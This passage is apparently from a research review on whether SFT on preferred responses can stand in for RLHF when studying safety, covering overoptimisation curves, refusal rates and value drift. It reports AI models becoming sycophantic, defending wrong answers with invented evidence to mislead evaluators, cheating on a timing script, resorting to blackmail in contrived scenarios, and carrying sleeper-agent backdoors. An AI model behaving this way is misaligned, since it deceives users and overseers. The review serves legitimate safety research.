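The closest comparison for RLHF itself is the experiment in which SFT restored suppressed refusals and PPO did not. The result fits the idea that SFT disturbs existing behaviour more than PPO does, but the two runs were not matched, and the disturbance here made the model safer.

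A safety measure that survives harmless SFT on unfamiliar text has thus passed a fairly demanding test of *accidental* forgetting. RLHF can also weaken refusals by rewarding compliance, and a model can lose them that way without forgetting anything else. SFT on a harmless task doesn't test for this, however much training it involves.

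## Which training stage changes safety behaviour in a full pipeline?

An RLHF pipeline normally begins with SFT, so researchers can test a model after each stage to see when its behaviour changes. Most studies that do this find the larger change at the SFT stage. This does not show that SFT can stand in for RLHF, because SFT can change behaviour more than RLHF does and still be a poor substitute for it. Most of these studies also use SFT data that contain no preference judgements, so their results have little bearing on SFT on preferred responses.

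### Five measures in a small RLHF pipeline

Li and colleagues did use preferred responses for SFT, so their SFT checkpoint is the model that the substitute would produce, and they could compare it with the model from the full pipeline. They started from three pretrained Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. The study dates from 2024, and all four models are small and old by current standards.

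The SFT stage used about 100,000 preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The researchers then applied PPO and DPO separately to each SFT model. PPO used a public reward model trained on the same pairs, which picked the preferred response in 69% of held-out cases.

The table shows the training stage at which each change arose. The last column gives the change relative to the pretrained model's score, rather than in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both algorithms.

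| Measure | SFT stage | PPO or DPO stage | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Most of the rise | Smaller change | Up 150% |
| Truthfulness | Most of the fall | Smaller change | Down 25% |
| Ethics errors | Fall | Further fall | Down 31% |
| Privacy leakage | Small part of the rise | Most of the rise | Up 12% |
| Toxicity | Slight rise | Fall | No clear change |

A researcher who stopped after SFT would have reached the right conclusion about stereotypes, because the share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, mostly during SFT. The researcher would also have correctly found that truthfulness fell. That fall of a quarter may be only a few percentage points, because the starting score may have been low, and guessing among four or five options already scores 20–25%.

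For ethics, the models read 983 short descriptions of wrongful acts and answered whether each was wrong. They missed 56.8% before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. SFT accounted for part of the improvement, so a study using SFT alone would have found an improvement but underestimated its size.

The ethics and stereotype results may both come from a greater tendency to say yes. Both tests end their questions with "Between Yes and No, I choose". "Yes" is always the correct answer in the ethics test and always the biased one in the stereotype test, so this tendency would improve the ethics results and worsen the stereotype results. Li and colleagues count ethics as the one clear benefit of RLHF, but none of the 983 acts in their test is harmless, so it can't distinguish better moral judgement from a habit of agreeing.

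A study that used only SFT would have been most misleading about privacy, where it would have missed most of the increase in leakage. Across 1,800 requests for personal details that the models were supposed to keep private, leakage rose mainly under PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that comparing responses, especially for helpfulness, teaches a model to comply with the user's latest request.

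Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO. Each model wrote five continuations for each of about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. The toxicity score is the average, across openings, of the most toxic continuation's score. The same pattern appeared with harmless openings and with instructions to be rude, although the changes were often within the error bars.

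Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the preferred responses had an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, whereas PPO and DPO also learn from comparisons that usually favour the less toxic response. The explanation is convincing for PPO and DPO but incomplete for SFT, because imitation raises toxicity only if the pretrained model was less toxic than the data. The researchers scored dialogue responses in the data but sentence continuations from the models, so those scores don't show whether the pretrained model was less toxic.

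None of the five measures tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. SFT on preferred responses would have shown the right direction of change for three of them. It would have missed most of the rise in privacy leakage and suggested a small increase in toxicity that the full pipeline did not produce.

### What the final model inherits from SFT

Some of this agreement comes from the design, because PPO began from the SFT model, which had already learned from the preferred responses. Suppose SFT raises a bias score from 0.35 to 0.80 and PPO adds another 0.02. The SFT score then predicts the final score almost perfectly. But PPO applied directly to the pretrained model might have ended at 0.40, and researchers couldn't tell this from the pipeline's results. They would have to run each method separately from the same starting model.

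PPO's effect also looks smaller because it comes after SFT. If a model already agrees with 80% of stereotypes after SFT, PPO can raise that figure by at most 20 percentage points. The KL penalty in this pipeline is based on distance from the SFT model, so it discourages PPO from undoing SFT's changes, while SFT had no such penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

Even within one study, the share of a change that comes from SFT can vary widely. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's own text, which falls as the model concentrates on fewer continuations. They write that the narrowing stems from SFT and that the later stages reinforce it. Their figures support this for some models only:

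| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After PPO | SFT's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 92% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 40% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 75% |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 42% |

With the same data, SFT caused nearly all of the narrowing in one model and less than half in two others. Training settings may explain some of this difference. PPO's initial learning rate was four times SFT's for the two smaller models and equal to it for the two larger ones. The claim that most of the change happens during SFT therefore reflects particular models and settings as much as the methods.

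Li and colleagues also tried to trace each change in behaviour to individual training examples. For SFT they could estimate how each example affected the language model, but PPO trains on responses that the model generates itself, so there they had to estimate how each pair affected the reward model instead. The PPO estimates can identify pairs that taught the reward model something undesirable, but they can't show whether the language model went on to exploit it.

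### How stances change during SFT and preference training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed a different behaviour through the pipeline, the positions models take on topics such as immigration and abortion. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 such topics to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

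They call the change in a stance over a training stage its drift:

$$M_s(T) = v_{\mathrm{after}}(T)_s - v_{\mathrm{before}}(T)_s$$

Here $v(T)_s$ is the average probability that an answer on topic $T$ takes stance $s$. A drift of 0.38 means the stance became 38 percentage points more common.

SFT quickly moved the models towards the stances in its data. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant responses are neutral. Training Llama-3-3B on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38, and this share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca is a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, and 67% of its relevant responses are supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 0.01 but the share of supportive answers by 0.15. Neither dataset's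 makers had set out to teach political stances.

Bhatia and colleagues then ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Helpful and Harmless. These are the drifts on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
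| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which seems to understate it. It is smaller than the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat, but all three algorithms made the model less neutral on all three topics, and SimPO's drift of 0.27 on climate change exceeds the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration. Safety researchers would not call a 24-point fall in refusals minimal.

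The researchers attribute the small drifts to the data. In standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same stance and differ in style or length, so the labels give little information about which stance is preferred. To test this explanation, the researchers generated new pairs of responses for 9,453 prompts, with one response supporting a position and the other opposing it. They labelled every supportive response as preferred in one version of the dataset and every opposing response as preferred in the other.

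With this wide gap in values, the results depended heavily on the algorithm. When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, but PPO didn't change it. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way there, and PPO lowered support by just 0.02.

The preference data don't explain the PPO result very well. PPO moved support for immigration by 0.11 on UltraFeedback, where the pairs hardly differ in stance, but didn't move it on pairs designed to differ. Bhatia and colleagues point to the KL penalty, and found that PPO moved stances further when they lowered its weight $\beta$. The near-zero result therefore applies to PPO with a particular KL penalty and doesn't show a general limit of RLHF.

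They report that a smaller $\beta$ kept the DPO model closer to its starting point. The formula for the RLHF optimum, which DPO shares, predicts the opposite. Their DPO runs probably stopped well short of that optimum, so the theory is not a reliable guide to the size of an effect.

A stance on immigration is not a safety behaviour in the usual sense, and a model could change its stances without answering harmful requests more often. In a footnote to their revised paper, Bhatia and colleagues cite work on Gemini as evidence that the pattern extends to safety.

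### Gemini without its later stages

In Google DeepMind's June 2026 comparison, two Gemini models behaved much the same after SFT alone as their production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

Some tests measured how often a model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, or refused a harmless request that looked harmful. Others presented a dilemma in a single prompt and recorded how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it noticed that it was in a test. In a coding task, the model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script it was not allowed to edit, and an automated rater checked whether it cheated. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio through the models and looked for unwanted behaviour in the models' reasoning and answers.

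Agreement across all these tests is much stronger evidence than a similar result on one refusal benchmark, and the models tested were far larger than those in the academic studies.

The results on user prompts are less informative than one would expect from the number of prompts. The team warns that many of the flagged responses are probably false positives, which make two models look more alike than they are. For example, if a rater wrongly flags about 4% of responses, and two models' true rates of some behaviour are 0.5% and 1%, the measured rates will be about 4.5% and 5%, so a twofold difference will look small on the chart. The error bars reflect uncertainty in the tests but not variation between training runs.

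One reader of the post also asked how the pretrained models had scored before SFT. The post credits "the combination of pretraining and SFT", but without those scores nobody can tell how much each contributed. Another asked whether SFT here includes all training with an imitation loss, such as training a model on responses it gave under a special system prompt. A third suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. If so, the comparison reflects how Google trains Gemini rather than what reinforcement learning can do. Meta relied heavily on RLHF for safety in Llama 2, which suggests that developers' safety training does differ in this way.

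Google DeepMind concluded that SFT looks like a good place to intervene to make Gemini safer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the comparison among projects meant to influence the production models. This conclusion depends on SFT having a large effect, whether or not SFT resembles reinforcement learning.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT causes an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that display it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind investigated why this often works poorly, using three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone:

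- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly says that it is wrong.
- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises recent documents.
- **Blackmail:** the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on several versions of a dataset, with the same 10,000 prompts but responses from different teacher models. The prompts came from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits. The trained model showed date confusion and blackmail when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not with the original Olmo responses, which came from two other reasoning models. Results with two more teachers fit the same pattern, in which students tended to score higher on these traits when their teachers did.

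Students matched their teachers only approximately. They were less confused about the date but more prone to blackmail. Negative emotion depended much more on the prompts in the dataset than on which model answered them.

Next, the team changed only a small part of the dataset. For date confusion, this was the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where a response involved role play. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts hardly changed it. After deletion, the model seems to learn the trait from related behaviour in the rest of the data, whereas replacement responses teach it a different behaviour.

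Some behaviour also spread from very few examples. The team used Gemini's responses for 89 prompts that one of the models had refused (less than 1% of the dataset) and Olmo's for the rest. Blackmail increased, although the prompts had no obvious connection to it. The team calls these results preliminary and can't yet identify which features of the data pass on the traits.

Choosing the preferred response in each pair also filters the data. If one model wrote both responses, dropping the rejected one removes that model's worse answers but keeps its traits, including many that no labeller would notice, and SFT on the preferred responses can pass those traits on. A reward model can ignore a trait that both responses share, because it doesn't help predict which one was preferred. These experiments didn't use preference data, but they give a reason to expect that SFT on another model's preferred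 responses will change safety behaviour in ways that the preferences don't explain.

Even if Gemini acquires its safety behaviour during SFT, reinforcement learning may have originally produced that behaviour in a teacher model that supplied the SFT data. The team notes that once a teacher has acquired a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, SFT can transfer it to later models fairly easily.

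### Later stages in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers release checkpoints from each stage of training, so other groups can test the intermediate stages as well as the beginning and end. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Each branch goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests, with one response per request. An automated judge decided whether each final answer was unsafe.

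| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, SFT cut the Instruct model's unsafe rate by 30.6 points, and the later stages added back 5.0. SFT had the larger effect in absolute terms, but the later stages doubled the SFT model's unsafe rate. They therefore matter a great deal in studies of safety degradation, which usually start from a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

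Latif and colleagues report that DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and that reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Someone who compared only the SFT and final Instruct models on that benchmark would see a difference of 0.9 points, which could well be noise, and might conclude that safety had not changed in between. Google DeepMind compared Gemini at the same two stages, so its result doesn't rule out that later stages changed safety in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out.

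Other Olmo checkpoints went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for a model trained on instruction following to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model. So reinforcement learning can change safety behaviour a lot, in either direction, without prior SFT. Its small effect at the end of a pipeline may be partly due to SFT leaving little for it to change.

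Latif and colleagues caution that the checkpoints differ in data and objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the method's effect. Rewards for tasks such as maths and code usually come from a checker, which makes these runs closer to RLVR than to RLHF. A model without SFT may also give few unsafe answers because it gives few useful answers of any kind.

A training stage can seem harmless because the safety test is too easy. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that a larger Olmo model answered none of 200 harmful requests in English, but answered 13.7% of the translations of those requests into other languages. So if two checkpoints both answer none of the harmful requests in English, the training between them may still have affected refusals.

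Models that are similar after SFT can also diverge later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the refusal rates of the two model copies moved apart under DPO. They also moved apart when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, which both copies learned about equally well. The SFT checkpoint therefore didn't determine how often the final model would refuse.

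The persistence of early safety training may not be specific to SFT, since the lasting gains in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* came from DPO. SFT comes first in most pipelines, so studies of those pipelines can't easily separate the effect of SFT from the effect of coming first.

### From the largest effect to a good substitute

It is reasonable to infer from these results that if the SFT-only and production versions of a model behave alike on a set of tests, its developer can try out safety measures on the SFT version and save the cost of the later stages. The doubling of Olmo's unsafe rate on AILuminate shows that an early checkpoint used this way still needs occasional checks against the finished model from the same pipeline.

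The Gemini result gives little support for using SFT on preferred responses as a substitute for RLHF, because a production SFT mixture differs from the preferred responses in a preference dataset. Developers choose the mixture's prompts and responses to teach particular behaviours, and can include refusals of the requests they want the model to refuse. A public preference dataset may contain pairs in which both responses comply. Production SFT's ability to instil refusals is therefore not evidence that SFT on preferred responses will instil them, or that it will weaken them as much as RLHF would.

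A small effect from later stages can be evidence against using SFT on preferred responses as a substitute for RLHF, because SFT may still have a large effect. Suppose 67% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in a dataset support some position, and the model supports it 30% of the time before RLHF. The labels contain no preference for the position, so an accurate reward model would not reward a move away from 30%. SFT on the preferred responses would push the model towards 67%, so a researcher who used it to predict the effect of RLHF would report a shift of up to 37 points that RLHF would not cause.

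SFT on Bhatia and colleagues' wide-gap data would be misleading in the same direction. Every preferred response in one version supported the position, so SFT that fitted those responses would have made the model supportive nearly every time. PPO left the model's support for immigration unchanged, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and DPO by 0.53. Bhatia and colleagues didn't run SFT on these pairs, so its effect is unknown, but a single SFT result couldn't match all three algorithms because their effects differ so widely.

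The error is harder to predict when the later stage changes something that SFT does not. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, PPO caused most of the privacy leakage, and SFT on the preferred responses contributed little. PPO also reversed a slight rise in toxicity from SFT. A researcher who imitated PPO with more SFT on the same responses would be repeating a step whose effects on both measures had differed from PPO's.

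## Which safety failures come from optimising a reward?

SFT on preferred responses teaches a model the behaviour in those responses, which it may also generalise to other prompts. RLHF can also teach behaviour that appears nowhere in the dataset, because it searches for text that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model is sometimes wrong.

### How a scoring error becomes a habit

Suppose a preference dataset contains many questions about mild symptoms, such as a blocked nose, and labellers tend to prefer answers that reassure the user. The reward model learns to give credit for reassurance. No pair in the dataset is about chest pain, but some of the prompts used for PPO are. The model being trained advises urgent care in 99 of every 100 answers about chest pain, and in the remaining one it tells the user not to worry. Training then goes as follows:

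1. The model writes a batch of answers, a few of them reassuring.
2. The reward model overrates the reassuring ones, because it gives the same credit for reassurance as it did for blocked noses.
3. Those answers score better than expected, so the update makes them more likely.
4. The model writes more of them in the next batch, which gives the next update more of them to reinforce.

If each round multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by 1.5, a rate of about 1% rises to only about 2% after two rounds, but it reaches 37% after ten and 97% after twenty. The KL penalty slows this growth and eventually stops it, at a level that depends on $\beta$ and the size of the error.

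A reward model's underrating of some responses doesn't cancel out its overrating of others, because reinforcement learning makes the overrated responses more likely and the underrated ones less likely. Both changes inflate the average score relative to the actual quality of the responses.

SFT on a fixed dataset has no such cycle. The model might carry a reassuring tone over from questions about blocked noses to questions about chest pain, but training doesn't reward it for doing so, and the examples don't change when its answers do. Labellers' mistakes still matter, because SFT also imitates wrongly preferred answers, but their share of the data stays fixed. Iterative methods such as SuperHF do have this cycle.

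### How much optimisation helps before it does harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) produced the curves that later work builds on. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each small reward model, using PPO or best-of-$n$, and scored the results with the large one. They treated the large model's score as the true reward and set it to 0 for the starting model.

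The true reward followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The true reward rises at first, then falls as the second term grows, even though the small reward model's score is still rising.

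The best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

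Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to more than one kind of error. If the small reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, optimisation partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high. If that noise is normally distributed with the same variance as the true reward, only half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. But such noise can't make the true reward fall. The fall probably comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

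SFT on preferred responses would barely move along these curves. In the idealised case where the starting model generates the pairs, it reaches at most 0.19 nats, or $d = 0.44$. It also selects responses directly by their labels, so it has no fitted score to exploit. SFT that memorises its data moves much further, but towards the preferred responses rather than a reward model's errors. Either way, an SFT experiment can't show when RLHF on the same data would start to do harm.

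A KL penalty did not prevent the fall in true reward either. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and they conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

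*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

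DPO also overoptimises, even though it never samples new responses, so the sampling cycle can't be the only cause. When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, the probability they lose must go to text that nobody compared. SFT on preferred responses lacks both this route to overoptimisation and the sampling cycle.

The amount of preference data also limits how much optimisation can achieve. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not help, but four times as much data did. They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later proposed. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

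$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

With $p$ at 1% and a dataset of 170,000 comparisons, about the size of Helpful and Harmless, the second term is about 8.1 nats. Allowing more divergence than that can't raise the limit and risks optimising for errors. Ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats. Nobody can measure $p$ for a real dataset, so these figures are only illustrative.

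The experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the general shape. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons and fitted small reward models to between 600 and 300,000 of them. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, the best true reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.992), although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a language model against the reward models, so the result still needs testing with PPO, and also with human labels.

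These curves measure average reward and do not separately measure refusals or truthfulness. A model could become less safe while its true reward is still rising if the labeller, human or automated, rates unsafe answers higher. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong, may be one such failure.

### Sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five commercial and open assistants. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. These models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest.

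Their analysis of preference data has held up better. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Helpful and Harmless on 23 features, then used the results to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. When they optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so the slight preference for agreement in the data did not determine the outcome.

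Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the result can go either way. They start from the RLHF optimum and arrive at the same covariance that *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* derived for safety. If a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$ before training, RLHF changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\mathrm{agree}} - m_{\mathrm{correct}})}{Z}$$

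where $m_{\mathrm{agree}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that agree with the claim and answers that correct it. When $\beta$ is large, only the average rewards matter. When it is small, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction, as the rare polished answers did in the earlier compliance example.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and for each generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

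This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers had measured the difference in reward on another model's answers. They also found that a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic overall than the matching SFT model. That comparison shows the effect of adding PPO to an instruction-tuned model, but it doesn't test SFT on the preferred responses.

A newer study questions how much of the problem comes from human preferences. Agreement is often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both whether a user's claim deserved agreement and how agreeable each response was. They applied it to three datasets of human comparisons:

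| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative by 23.4 percentage points in the Chatbot Arena dataset and 3.4 in Helpful and Harmless, but slightly less agreeable in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

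However, a weak preference for agreement is more reassuring about SFT than about RLHF. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and Helpful and Harmless. In the earlier idealised example, a similar 60 to 40 split hardly changed a behaviour under SFT on a model's own pairs but made it dominant under RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$. The real effect of RLHF could be much smaller, since a good reward model might learn to reward agreement only when the user is right.

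Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured amplification with another reward rather than training on these preferences. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they used Claude Opus to draft one grading rubric that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, scoring its answers with a judge that followed one of the rubrics.

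After 10 steps, models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, by which point the emphasising rubrics had produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. Repeated sampling and reinforcement should produce this pattern, but the effect is small for rubrics chosen to produce it. Compared with a neutral judge, the emphasising rubrics added only 2 points, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in either direction. Putting a short profile of the user before the question, without any further training, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

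An SFT study would detect some sycophancy. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, agreement with stereotypes more than doubled, mostly during SFT on preferred responses. But SFT can't show whether a slight preference for agreement in the data would keep growing under reward optimisation.

### Answers that convince people without being right

Gao and colleagues treated the large reward model as always correct, so their curves leave out human labellers' mistakes. Labellers sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right. A reward model trained on their judgements can learn the same weakness, and the language model may then get better at exploiting it.

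Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. They first trained Llama-2-7B on people's answers and arguments, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on correct programs, then trained both with PPO. For the reading task, they ran PPO with two reward models, a task-specific one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena preferences. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

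They then recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. The evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after PPO.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
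| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs barely became more correct in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. After PPO, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the common errors that people look for.

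Both models are small and old, and current ones may behave differently. The evaluators also had only three minutes, far too little time to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But hurried labelling can't explain why the model learned to mislead, at least with the task-specific reward model, because that reward model was fitted to judgements people made without a time limit.

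Wen and colleagues compared PPO with the SFT model it started from, so they did not test SFT on preferred responses either. If labellers preferred the more convincing of two wrong arguments, SFT would train the model to imitate it, which would probably make the model somewhat more misleading. But SFT would not have the model try new arguments and reinforce those that were rewarded, as PPO does. A study using SFT would therefore probably find the right direction of change but underestimate its size.

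### Teaching the failure by SFT instead

Researchers often test detection methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given faults through SFT. Wen and colleagues checked whether one such method also worked on behaviour that emerged from RLHF.

The method was a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Earlier work had tested it on *Sleeper Agents*, a model that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3% on that model, where chance is 50%, but did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

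A detection method that works on an SFT imitation may therefore fail on the behaviour the imitation is meant to represent. But the two cases differ in more than training method, because the fine-tuned model had learned a deliberate switch between good and bad code, whereas the RLHF model may have had no internal sign that a convincing answer was wrong. Still, the result fits what Szablewski and colleagues found with their model organisms.

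Imitation can reproduce some effects of reinforcement learning given the right examples, as Shenfeld and colleagues showed for forgetting. SFT on responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes might copy the visible behaviour well enough to study its consequences. It couldn't show whether reinforcement learning would have produced such responses, or how much optimisation that would take. Preferred responses in an ordinary dataset are even less suitable for studying this kind of exploitation, because people chose them before the reward model was fitted.

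### Failures without human preferences

Much of this evidence comes from rewards other than human preferences:

| Study | Source of the reward | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Small reward models fitted to a larger one's labels | Best-of-$n$, PPO |
| Aouad and colleagues | Small reward models fitted to a larger one's labels | Best-of-$n$, reweighting |
| Sharma and colleagues | Preference model fitted partly to human preferences | Best-of-$n$, reinforcement learning |
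| Shapira and colleagues | Public reward models | Best-of-$n$ |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | AI judge with a written rubric | GRPO |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reward models fitted to human judgements | PPO |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests | PPO |
| *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* | Correct answer and correct format | PPO, GRPO |

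The cycle of sampling and reinforcement is the same for all of these rewards, so the studies can show how optimisation exploits a flawed score, but not which flaws human preferences contain. According to the work cited in *Bait*, a deliberately harmful reward can do more damage than harmful SFT.

A reward that doesn't refer to safety can also weaken it. The search-agent study trained Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching. It rewarded them for giving exactly the right answer in the required format, but their refusal scores stayed at around 92% for Qwen and 97% for Llama.

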